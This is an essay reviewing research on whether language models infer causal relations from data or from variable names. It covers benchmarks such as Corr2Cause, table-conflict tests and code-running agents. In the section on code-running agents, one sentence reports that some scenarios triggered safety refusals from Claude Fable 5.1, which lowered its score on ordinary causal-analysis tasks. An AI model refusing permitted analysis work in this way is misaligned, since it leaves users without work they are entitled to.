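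It is doubtful that the data contradicted the names. The paper says in one place that the reversal switched the numerical data and in another that it preserved the data values. If every column kept its own numbers, there was no conflict, because data generated by one causal graph never fit the reversed graph better than the original. A reversed chain is Markov equivalent to the original, so the data fit both equally well. On a real lawn, rain and a randomly timed sprinkler each wet the grass, and correctly labelled data show that the two are independent. Reversing the arrows would make wet grass a common cause of both, which implies that they are correlated, so the data would fit the reversed graph worse. On this reading, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right answer on Galton's data and was penalised for it with a score of 0.13.

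If the researchers did move numbers between columns, the names and the data could have conflicted. To confirm that, we would need to know that an algorithm such as LiNGAM recovers the reversed graph from the rearranged table.

The scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. On the cement data, 97% of the links GPT-4 Turbo reported matched the original graph and 85% matched the reversed one. A link can't match both a graph and its full reversal, so either the two figures describe different sets of answers or the "reversed" graph kept most of the original arrows.

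An appendix to the same paper describes a better test. Cai and colleagues simulated data for pairs of variables using non-Gaussian noise, so the causal direction can be determined from the numbers alone. In one example, the child's height causes the father's. LiNGAM was right every time, while GPT-4 Turbo was right 20% of the time on Galton's variables and 16% on average across the nine datasets. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the model was probably relying on the variables' names. However, it is unclear from the paper whether every simulated relation contradicted the direction the names suggest.

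Explaining the LiNGAM procedure in the prompt raised the average only to 21%. But the procedure is nearly impossible to carry out just by reading rows of numbers, and a model that can't do the calculation has little besides the names on which to base its answer.

### Conclusions stated in words

Cai and colleagues also ran a cleaner test that required no calculation. Each prompt named two causally related variables, explained how to interpret a LiNGAM analysis, and gave a result. For each of the 106 pairs of variables, there were four possible results: the first variable caused the second, the second caused the first, there was no causal relation, or the direction was undefined. When the direction was undefined, the model should use its own knowledge.

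| Accuracy (%) | Undefined | No relation | Expected direction | Counterintuitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 100 | 96 | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 100 | 98 | 44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 98 | 87 | 75 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 8 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 38 | 94 | 92 | 77 |
| Mistral after fine-tuning | 58 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 followed the analysis in only 44% of the counterintuitive cases. It always accepted a result of "no causal relation", even though this contradicted its knowledge and all the pairs were in fact causally related. It departed from the analysis only when the analysis reversed the direction of causation. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often answered "no causal relation" even when the outcome was undefined, so that answer is weaker evidence that they followed the analysis.

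All these models are several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The last row is of more lasting interest because it shows the effect of fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task). Fine-tuning a small model for 33 minutes on 1,200 examples made it follow the analysis every time. How far a model defers to a stated result therefore depends partly on training, and can change without any change in its ability to analyse data.

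Always deferring to the data isn't ideal either. LiNGAM depends on assumptions about the noise. If its analysis indicated that children's heights cause their fathers' heights, a statistician would question those assumptions first. Cai and colleagues accept that knowledge may be more reliable than noisy data.

The paper also states the rules for interpreting the analysis in reverse. In the earlier LiNGAM example, X was the cause because only predicting Y from X left an independent residual, but the paper's rule would name Y as the cause. If the prompts contained the same error, a model could have been marked wrong for applying LiNGAM correctly. This can't fully explain GPT-4's results, because it gave the answer marked correct in 98% of the cases with the expected direction.

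In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested newer models on causal chains. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) a premise and asked whether one event causes another. To answer, the models had to combine the premise with something they already knew.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
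| Adds to knowledge | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts knowledge | Heavy rain expands deserts. Does it promote cactus growth? | about 50% |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not fix its errors when the premise contradicted its knowledge, and fine-tuning it on 160 examples helped only slightly. The same fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90% when the premise only added information.

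Guessing would also get 50% on these yes/no questions, so neither source clearly prevailed. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as swinging between the premise and stored knowledge. Conflict doesn't explain some of the difficulty, since the models already made many errors about Timmy. The questions can also be ambiguous. The intended answer about cacti is presumably yes, because cacti grow in deserts, but the premise doesn't rule out that too much water rots a cactus.

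A model's answer may also fail to reflect information it has extracted from the prompt. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested older open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 CLadder questions whose stated evidence goes against common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' one-word answers were right 35% to 53% of the time, but a simple classifier that read their internal activity identified the right answer at least 97% of the time. In one model, copying in the internal activity from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers.

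They interpret this as the network representing the evidence internally but answering from common sense. There are reasons to be cautious about this. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing two probabilities is enough to answer many CLadder questions, and a classifier trained on ordinary CLadder questions could learn that shortcut and apply it to the contrary ones. Vamosi describes the contrary questions in CLadder as ones in which a randomly chosen, unrelated concept replaces one variable, so many of them may be odd without contradicting any firm belief. Accuracy near 50% also looks more like guessing than reliance on common sense, which should have led to far more wrong answers than right ones.

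### Altered facts in a table

A table can contradict a model's knowledge of single facts as well as relations. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) made two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with altered details such as capitals, club countries and birth dates. They wrote 214 matched pairs of questions and instructed ten models to use only the tables in the prompt. This meets the condition for a fair test, because the table contains the answer and the models are told which source to trust.

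| Accuracy (%), real facts / altered facts | One table | Linked tables | Linked tables with dates or comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98 / 100 | 95 / 89 | 95 / 89 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 / 100 | 95 / 85 | 77 / 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 / 97 | 90 / 70 | 66 / 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89 / 69 | 78 / 35 | 41 / 31 |

The better models read altered facts from a single table almost perfectly. They made more errors when they had to connect several tables, for example to find a player's club in one and the club's country in another. A model that has found the club may supply the country from memory instead of looking it up. Wang and Liu inspected answers that had changed and saw explanations that relied on real-world knowledge, but they have not yet classified the errors systematically.

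They conclude that the gap in accuracy between real and altered facts grows as questions get harder. That is true of GPT-5.4 Mini, but for most of the ten models the gap was larger for linked tables than for the hardest questions. Weak models got so many of the hardest questions wrong with real facts that altered facts could not lower their scores much further.

The models tested were mostly small or inexpensive, and the prompts didn't ask them to reason step by step. The results show that telling a model to use only the data may not be enough to make it do so. The results don't show how a model judges whether one column affects another, because no single cell contains that answer.

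### Relations learned from examples

When a prompt contains examples instead of a stated conclusion, the model itself has to infer the contrary relation. In *The CRISTAL Method*, Kaufmann, Neubürger and colleagues (2026) generated financial data for 200 imaginary companies in three categories: "high growth", "stable" and "time-bomb". They showed models labelled examples and asked them to classify other companies. Then they swapped the labels "high growth" and "time-bomb", so that healthy finances now indicated a time-bomb.

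After the exchange, the accuracy of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 70B fell to chance. The examples contained enough information, since a Bayesian program could classify companies well after only five. But most of the models tested were already close to chance with the ordinary labels, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed below 50% even with 80 examples. About half of the companies were stable, so always answering "stable" would have done about as well. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the labels' meanings overrode the data, because the models had hardly learned the relation before the exchange.

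Simpler tests with exchanged labels have given opposite results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learned reversed labels for positive and negative reviews. Its main evidence is that no prediction matched both the true label and the reversed label, but none could, because the two labels are always different. It is more informative that 52% to 53% of predictions matched the reversed labels, about what guessing would give. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little more than a billion parameters learned a consistent exchange of labels, so small size alone doesn't prevent it.

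The best evidence on recent models comes from *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which altered each of 20 historical scientific laws, for instance by changing an exponent or adding an interaction between inputs. Nine models received a description of the system and four observations from either the true or the altered version. In one task, the prompt included both formulas and the model had to work out which applied. In the other, it had to find the formula unaided. Success required accurate predictions and exactly the right formula.

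| Success with four observations (%) | Choosing: true law | Choosing: altered law | Unaided: true law | Unaided: altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 97 | 65 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 88 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90 | 40 | 55 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 92 | 48 | 53 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 82 | 38 | 48 | 0 |

Choosing between two formulas is a fair conflict test because Zhao and colleagues confirmed that each formula fails on observations from the other version. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did about as well with the altered laws as with the true ones. The other three models in the table did much worse with the altered laws. The strongest models can therefore follow the data even when it contradicts a familiar law, if the prompt states the alternative formula.

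The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws kept the models from accepting the altered ones. But four observations fit many different formulas, and a model that knows the true law can use it to fill in what the observations leave out. This knowledge doesn't help when the law has been altered. Repeating the test with anonymised names would show whether familiarity with the real laws hurt the models or only stopped helping them.

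The results were different when GPT-6 Astra had more data and only had to predict accurately, without finding the exact formula. On 24 laws taken from papers published in 2026, it made accurate predictions for 65% of the altered versions after eight observations. It often fitted a polynomial that predicted well but didn't match the law. When it chose its own experiments, it predicted accurately for only 31% within eight steps, so the usefulness of the data also depended on who selected them.

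All of these prompts asked the model to find a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), twelve models explored simulated worlds with altered physics, without a research task or any hint that something was unusual. Only one made any discoveries. Models evidently find it harder to notice and investigate a conflict between their observations and what they know than to choose correctly once a prompt has pointed out that possibility.

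### Giving new data too much weight

The errors described so far mostly came from relying too much on knowledge. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models choose experiments in batches, using real results from seven datasets about proteins, chemical reactions and materials. The models had to learn which ingredients or mutations work best, a relation between a choice and its outcome.

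One version of the prompt gave the real chemical names and properties, a second replaced most of the names but kept the properties, and a third disguised the whole problem as a choice among items such as cars, animals and trees. On average, the full chemical information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, compared with the disguised version, but this estimate is uncertain and the information sometimes made results worse.

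Akke and colleagues tested whether the models gave the data too much weight by estimating how strongly each model believed in each option before and after every batch. A rational agent can't expect its belief to change in a particular direction. If it is 80% sure that an ingredient is best, new results may move it to 90% or 70%, but the possible changes, weighted by their probability, should average zero. Otherwise, the agent should already have adjusted its belief. An agent is overreacting to new results if its confident beliefs tend to fall and its doubtful ones tend to rise. The opposite pattern would show that it holds too firmly to its initial views.

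The models overreacted with all three versions of the prompt. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones, which suggests that the first few results replaced most of their earlier beliefs. The researchers used another language model to read these beliefs from the written reasoning, which could introduce errors, but beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose showed a similar pattern.

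This seems to contradict the finding by Ma and colleagues that models still relied partly on the names after five contradicting examples. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Ma and colleagues used textbook formulas, which a model can be confident about, and made it answer without reasoning. In the chemistry task, the models could reason at length, but few chemists could predict which combination of ingredients would work best. A weakly held belief should change sooner, although the models changed their beliefs more than even a weak initial belief would justify.

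A model can give new results too much weight on average and still ignore them when a particular name carries a strong association. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 kept avoiding the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) in one chemical reaction, with or without reasoning and statistical tools. GPT-5.4 also chose one type of amino acid too often when the prompt named the protein TrpB, although that type did worse on average.

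A model can also react to data without learning the right lesson from it. Akke and colleagues found that the models kept choosing experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, even when they wrote that they intended to explore. The researchers suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that shuffling the experimental results barely affected how well a model performed. A model that stays close to the listed experiments will make similar choices whatever their results.

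Newer models also differ in how they respond to data. In *NIBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judged whether evidence supported, contradicted or left open a set of claims about brain scans. The test compared judgments made with and without the data, though it wasn't designed to make names and data conflict. With the data, overall accuracy rose from 59% to 73% for Claude and from 41% to 73% for GPT-6 Astra.

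On one of the three scientific questions, about how the protein tau changes over time, giving the models data raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 33% to 86% but lowered Claude's from 75% to 67%. Claude's usual answer changed from wrong to right on one claim and from right to wrong on three. The analyses behind the errors were reproducible, so the models had misinterpreted the results. Claude more often drew firm conclusions that the evidence didn't support, while GPT-6 Astra more often withheld a conclusion when the evidence was sufficient.

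## Whether models can find relations in data without help from meaning

If a user relabels the columns of the rain table X1 and X2, the names no longer suggest an answer, so the model has to find any relation in the data. The user could state that X1 and X2 correlate and ask what follows about causes, which takes reasoning but no arithmetic. The user could instead paste in 100 rows of ones and zeros, and the model would have to estimate the correlation by reading them. Or the user could supply a file and a programming tool, and the model could calculate the correlation of 0.6 with a line of code. A model can fail at one of these tasks and do well at another.

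### Reasoning from stated correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Corr2Cause. Each question lists every correlation and independence among two to six variables, named only by letters, and then proposes a causal relation. The correct answer is "yes" only if the relation holds in every causal graph that fits the list and has no hidden variables.

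In one example, A correlates with B, C correlates with B, and A is independent of C. Does A cause B?

1. A and C are independent, so they have no direct link. The links from A to B and from C to B remain.
2. If B were the middle of a chain or a common cause, A and C would correlate. They don't, so both arrows point to B.
3. Only one graph fits, and in that graph A causes B. The answer is yes.

This is the lawn example with letters in place of sprinkler, grass and rain. If A and C had instead been correlated, but independent given B, three graphs would have fitted the list. A causes B in only one of them, so the claim wouldn't have followed and the answer would have been no.

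The models of 2023 did little better than chance. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.29 for "yes" answers, while a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.26. GPT-4 answered 65% of the questions correctly, but a program that always answered "no" would have answered 85% correctly. The best of the 17 models, a small model called BART MNLI, had an F1 of 0.33.

After fine-tuning on about 206,000 examples, the best model scored 0.95, but its score fell to 0.68 when Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet in the test questions, so that A became Z and B became Y. GPT-2 Large fell from 0.94 to 0.32. The letters had no meaning to begin with, so the models can't have lost any semantic knowledge. They had probably learned patterns of wording that involved particular letters. A fall in accuracy on an anonymisation test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model was relying on the meaning of the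 original names.

Models trained to reason before answering do much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, explained the PC algorithm to two such models, first in a single prompt and then in four prompts, one for each stage. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, had newer models write down the graph in a fixed format and then answer the question from it. The format leaves a link undirected when the list doesn't determine its direction.

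| F1 on Corr2Cause | One prompt | Work split into stages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (tested in 2023) | 0.29 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 0.85 | 0.87 |

GPT-4 got no explanation of the PC algorithm, so some of the improvement since 2023 may come from better instructions. Instructions can't account for all of it, because Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar mention an earlier method that split PC into eight steps, and most of the models tested with it still scored below 0.50. The 2026 models in the table are small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may score higher.

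Most of the remaining errors seem to happen because the model loses track of intermediate steps. On one question with five variables, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly deleted the link between A and D, and concluded that A and C have no common effect. When it wrote down the graph first, it found that both cause D. Writing the same analysis as prose before answering lowered F1 from 0.73 to 0.68. When Sun and colleagues hid the list of correlations and substituted a graph that implied the opposite answer, the model switched its answer in 90% of cases, so it was evidently using the graph.

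Renaming hardly affected Qwen3.5-27B. Its F1 was 0.73 on the original questions and 0.72 on the renamed ones, in a single run of each. The comparison is rough because the renamed set has about twice as many questions, but the score did not collapse as in the earlier result. Both sets are public, so the model may have seen the questions in training. But a model that had learned only the letter patterns of the original set should have done badly on the renamed one.

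These scores are good evidence that current models can reason about causes without meaningful names. They are weaker evidence that models can discover causes in practice, because Corr2Cause gives the model a complete and correct list of independences. A scientist has to estimate the independences from a limited sample and can rarely rule out hidden causes.

### An argument that models must fail

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the early failures were unavoidable for models that learn from fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt.

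1. To choose reliably between two answers, a model must score the right one higher than the wrong one by some minimum margin.
2. A trained model behaves like a kernel predictor, a method that scores inputs using a fixed measure of their similarity. Such a method must give similar inputs similar scores. The difference is at most B × κ × √(2δ), where δ is how far the two inputs fall short of perfect similarity, κ limits the size of their internal representations and B limits the model's weights.
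3. As causal graphs grow, the descriptions of two different graphs can share almost all their text, so δ shrinks towards zero and the possible margin shrinks with it.

For example, if B is 10 and κ is 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a margin of up to 2, while a δ of 0.0002 allows only up to 0.2. The inequality in step 2 is correct for kernel predictors.

The argument's doubtful premise is that language models are kernel predictors. This requires that training barely change how the network represents its inputs. The premise also fits a quick answer better than written reasoning. Adding "yes" or "no" to the end of a long question produces two nearly identical texts, but chains of reasoning that reach opposite conclusions can differ in many places, so δ need not be small. The scores of reasoning models on Corr2Cause suggest that the obstacle is not decisive for graphs of up to six variables.

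The paper's main illustration is also wrong. It compares a chain with a common cause and claims that the two graphs have identical descriptions, need opposite answers and are not Markov equivalent. They are Markov equivalent, as the braking-distance example showed. Because their descriptions are identical, the correct Corr2Cause answer must be the same for both.

Roy and Parbhoo propose a remedy in which the model suggests several candidate graphs but doesn't choose between them. A separate program picks the question whose answer would best distinguish the candidates, such as "Does C change if we set A?", and asks the model. The program then updates the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. If it assumes that the model is wrong 10% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds of a graph that predicted it by nine, relative to one that didn't. The method raised GLM-5.1's F1 score on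 Corr2Cause from 0.34 to 0.93.

This procedure involves no actual interventions. The model answers from the same list of correlations, so its answers can help organise the reasoning but contain no new evidence. If the list fits both a chain and a common cause, the model can only guess how setting A would affect C. A laboratory could settle the question by setting A and measuring C, and the method of choosing informative questions would be valuable there.

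The paper also overstates how quickly the right graph can be found. For eight candidate graphs and an error rate of 1%, its formula guarantees at least a 92% chance of identifying the right graph after one question. But if the eight graphs are equally likely, one yes-or-no answer can identify the right one at most a quarter of the time. The proof seems to assume that every answer is evidence against every wrong graph.

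The reported scores are also hard to interpret. Without the method, GLM-5.1 answered only 38% of the questions correctly with reasoning turned on. That is far below the 85% from always answering "no", and below o3-mini's score a year earlier. A weak prompt may have made the improvement look larger than it was. Roy and Parbhoo also made a new test of 18,000 questions about graphs of 7 to 24 variables, and the correct answer to every question is "no". Their method got at most 86% right and a fine-tuned model got 52%. A program that always answered "no" would get 100%, so the test can't show that the method finds causes in large graphs.

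### Estimating a relation by reading numbers

Models can learn something from numbers with meaningless labels, since the predictions that Ma and colleagues studied kept improving with more examples. Deciding whether a treatment works is a different task, because it requires comparing two rates. Psychologists test people on it with contingency judgement, in which participants see a series of cases and then rate how well a possible cause produces an outcome. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave this task to language models, using data like these:

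| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

Of the 100 people who took the medicine, 40 got better, and 40% of those who didn't take it also recovered. The difference between the two rates is zero, and so is the correlation, because 40 × 60 − 60 × 40 = 0. The table therefore provides no evidence that the medicine works.

The models read a list of 20 to 100 patients, presented one at a time, rather than a table like this. They then rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). In all 1,000 scenarios, the recovery rate was the same with and without the medicine. GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. Gemini gave a rating of 0 20.5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini never did.

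Invented names such as "Glimber medicine" and "Drizzlemorn disorder" did not lower the ratings, and may have raised them slightly, so knowledge about particular drugs can't be the main cause of the error. But the names still contained words like "medicine", and the prompt described a doctor or researcher assessing a treatment, so a model could have relied on the general expectation that medicines help. Labels such as X1 and X2 would have been a stricter test.

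The rating scale is another problem. According to the paper, the instructions asked for a number from 1 to 100 but defined 0 as "non-effective", so a model that took the range literally could not give the correct answer. This could explain some of the missing zeros, but not an average of 76. More importantly, Carro and colleagues included no treatment that worked, so the study can't show whether the models ignored the data or used it but rated generously. If they ignored it, they would have given a useful drug the same 76 as a useless one, but if they used it, they might have given the useful drug 95. The study also had no human participants, didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and tested models that are now several generations old.

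Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine models, up to GPT-5.2, with 100 human participants per task. In one task, participants read about the behaviour of two animal communities, then chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good actions and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so about 69% of the actions were good in both. A second, similar task used two companies. In a third, participants judged how strongly two events were connected when the evidence was ambiguous.

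| | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated connection between events (1–7, 4 = uncertain) | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models inferred unsupported relations more often than people did. However, preferring a teammate from the larger community may be rational. Under the rule used earlier for coin flips, the estimated chance of a good action is (18 + 1) / (26 + 2), or 67.9%, for the larger community and (9 + 1) / (13 + 2), or 66.7%, for the smaller. There is more evidence that the larger community's good record isn't luck. Someone forced to choose might reasonably pick that community every time without believing that size and good behaviour are related.

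The models' choices in a control condition are more troubling. The larger community had 16 good actions and 8 bad ones, a slightly worse record than the smaller one's 9 and 4, and the same rule narrowly favours the smaller. The four models tested chose the smaller community only 22% to 35% of the time, though a reasoner who began with a stronger belief that both communities were average could defend choosing the larger one. When both communities had 13 actions, all four models usually chose the one with the better record, so they could use proportions when the amounts of evidence were equal.

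The third task is better evidence of a mistaken inference, because people and models saw the same ambiguous stories and the models rated the connections as stronger. In one story, a coworker's emails surged before a promotion decision. Ratings from four models fell to about 2.6 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, and rose to at least 6.6 when records confirmed one. The models responded to evidence, but they treated ambiguity as support for a connection. But the stories had meaningful content, so this result shows little about whether models can find relations in numbers alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap with people on all three tasks.

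### When observations and experiments disagree

Correct arithmetic can also lead to the wrong cause. Suppose that doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients.

| Recovered | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild illness | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All patients | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Patients who take the drug recover more often in both groups but less often overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If nobody recorded the severity, the data would make a helpful drug look harmful. An experiment that assigned the drug at random would show that it helps.

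Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small models from scratch to see which kind of evidence they would follow. The models had about 26 million parameters and learned only from artificial records, so they had no semantic knowledge. In each of 50 test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden cause made the two negatively correlated. The models saw a few records and had to predict Y for several values of X set by intervention. Each row below shows the results for a separately trained model.

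| Records in the prompt | Direction correct | Almost no effect | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Observations alone can't reveal the direction of an effect when a hidden cause is at work, so the first row doesn't show a failure to analyse data. The second row is more informative because the model had experimental records it could use, yet its predictions often followed the misleading correlation. Doubling the experimental records made no difference, but reducing the observations improved accuracy. Among 37 worlds where the outputs were usable throughout, the model got the direction right in 17 with four observations and 31 with one.

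The 41 correct answers in the last row should be read with some caution. Every true effect in the training and test worlds was positive, so a model that always answered "X raises Y" would have scored 50. Xun found such a bias by testing the models on data built from CLadder, where the experiments-only model got the direction backwards in 24 of the 27 worlds with a negative effect. After retraining on effects of both signs, it could infer the direction from experiments in worlds like those it had trained on, but the positive bias persisted on the CLadder data. This bias can't explain the reversals in the second row, since it would have prevented them.

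It is uncertain how far this extends to commercial language models, which have been trained on textbooks about hidden causes and randomised trials and can be told in the prompt which rows came from an experiment. In a larger version with 0.93 billion parameters, mixed records still produced more reversals than experiments alone (14 of 44 worlds against 3 of 50), but most of the experiments-only predictions now showed almost no effect. The study gives a reason to test whether a model misreads experimental results when someone adds misleading observations to the prompt, but no reason to expect the same error from a program that selects the experimental rows and compares their averages.

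### Running an analysis in code

A model that can run code can calculate the rates in the medicine table exactly, or run PC or LiNGAM on columns called X1, X2 and X3, instead of estimating by reading. It therefore avoids the limits on reading numbers. It is still subject to the limits of the algorithm it runs, and it has to choose the right analysis and interpret the output.

Leban and colleagues tested twelve such agents. Some of the data files in the tests are deliberately difficult. For example, an important variable may appear only as several noisy measurements, with true values for a small share of the rows. On an exam of 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra was right on 96% of those with a single correct verdict. For some of these, the correct verdict was that the data can't answer the question. On a harder exam of 200 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85%. Problems with running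 the tools were the least common kind of failure.

The agents had more trouble judging what their calculations could establish. In the irrigation story, the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so economists would call it an instrument. An instrument can help to estimate an effect despite a hidden cause, but only with further assumptions, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The agents' most common reasoning error was to claim, usually because of an instrument, that an effect could be calculated when the causal graph didn't allow it. They were also overconfident about precision. On both exams, their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval had the right centre but was too narrow.

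However, the exams don't test causal discovery from data alone, since every agent recovered the graph almost perfectly from the story. An agent with only the data file might do much worse.

It is less clear whether names still influence agents that run code. Leban and colleagues changed some stories and variable names but kept the underlying problem the same, and they report stable results. This suggests that the agents did not depend on particular familiar subjects. But the new names were also meaningful and agreed with the causal structure, so the test can't show what would happen with meaningless names or names that contradict the data. The subject of a story could also matter because some scenarios triggered safety refusals from Claude Fable 5.1, which lowered its score on the first exam.

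Names can also influence which hypotheses an agent tries. In the system described in *CauScientist* (2026), a language model proposes changes to a causal graph, and a statistical score determines whether they are accepted. *CauScientist* acknowledges that the model would have little to contribute if the names were anonymised, though the score should still reject its mistakes. However, the score is the Bayesian information criterion, which in its usual form gives Markov-equivalent graphs the same value, so some backwards arrows would be accepted.

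Statistical tools don't always correct a model's choice based on a name either. In Akke and colleagues' chemistry experiments, GPT-5.4 kept avoiding the best ligand even when it had such tools.

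## Whether a model can replace statistical causal inference

A model that judges causation from variable names alone gives the same answer for every dataset with the same column headings. More rows of data therefore can't correct its mistakes, and it can't detect differences between populations.

Suppose hospitals A and B both test large amounts of intravenous fluid as a treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hospital gives the fluid to randomly chosen patients and records the results under the headings "extra fluids" and "died". Hospital B has no ventilators for patients whose lungs fill with fluid.

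| Deaths | With extra fluids | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 10 points lower |
| Hospital B | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 10 points higher |

The treatment reduces deaths in one hospital and increases them in the other, so a judge given only the headings must be wrong about at least one of them. With 100 patients in each group, the margin of error on these differences would be about 12 points, and neither hospital could be confident of the direction. With 1,000 patients in each group, the margin falls to about 4 points, but the judge gives the same answer at either sample size.

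Real hospitals have also reported different results for similar treatments. *The Impact of EGDT on Sepsis Mortality* compared 145 patients treated under a new structured sepsis protocol at a hospital in Lebanon with 145 controls, and found fewer deaths under the protocol. *Effect of a tailored sepsis treatment protocol on patient outcomes* found no improvement at a hospital in Ethiopia. The protocols themselves may not explain the difference, because the Ethiopian hospital applied its protocol inconsistently and was treating a growing share of cancer patients. An analyst would need records of which patients received which treatments to weigh these explanations, and a model given only the words "sepsis protocol" and "death" wouldn't have those records.

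*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) demonstrates the problem with an actual model. The researchers asked it how each input should affect an outcome and used its answers as the prior in a regression. When the columns had labels such as X1 and X2 and the researchers shuffled their descriptions, the model's answers followed the descriptions and no longer matched the data. A prior of fixed strength gave results up to 53% worse than a weak prior. When the researchers used the data to set the prior's strength, the results were at most about 9% worse.

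The argument from identical headings applies fully only to a model that ignores the data. A model that gives the data some weight can correct itself, though perhaps slowly. A user can also describe the hospital in the prompt, but has to know which circumstances matter. If the user doesn't think to mention the ventilators, the two prompts will still be identical.

Some answers should also be the same in every setting. The correct causal graph for both hospitals has an arrow from fluids to death, so a model that draws the arrow from the variables' names is right about both. The hospitals differ in whether fluids help or harm patients, which the arrow doesn't show.

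### What statistics needs from outside the data

Statistical methods also need outside knowledge. Observations alone are often consistent with several Markov-equivalent graphs, and someone has to choose among them. An analyst who rules out an arrow from blood pressure to age is also judging by the column headings, and would be right to do so in any dataset with those two columns. This is why causal discovery software has long let users require or forbid particular arrows.

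A language model could supply some of this knowledge. The question is then which judgments may be based on variable names, and whether anything in the analysis can correct them when they are wrong.

### Comparisons that are not like for like

Reports that a language model beats PC or GES don't settle this question if only the model is given the variable names. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), for example, the models receive no data, while PC and GES receive 100 rows and don't use the names. The researchers left data out of the prompts to compare ways of prompting, and the design suits that purpose. But comparing the models with PC mostly shows whether the names or 100 rows of data contain more information about the graph.

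Scoring can add to the algorithms' disadvantage. The same paper counts each link without an arrowhead as two arrows, one in each direction. Suppose PC finds both links in the chain from rain to wet road to braking distance. It can't determine their directions, so the links count as four arrows, two of them correct. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. More data could not raise PC's score, but a language model could score 1 by using the meanings of the three names.

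The model also has an advantage on published networks, because it may remember the graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked GPT-5 nano to list the links of several networks from memory. It reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly, but got only 2 of the 15 links in a network about football.

Results on larger networks are much weaker. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) had a model draw graphs without data and counted the links that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to correct each graph. A graph with no links would need one correction for each true link.

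| Network | Corrections to an empty graph | To a graph from names only | To a graph from fuller information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 25 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| Insurance | 52 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
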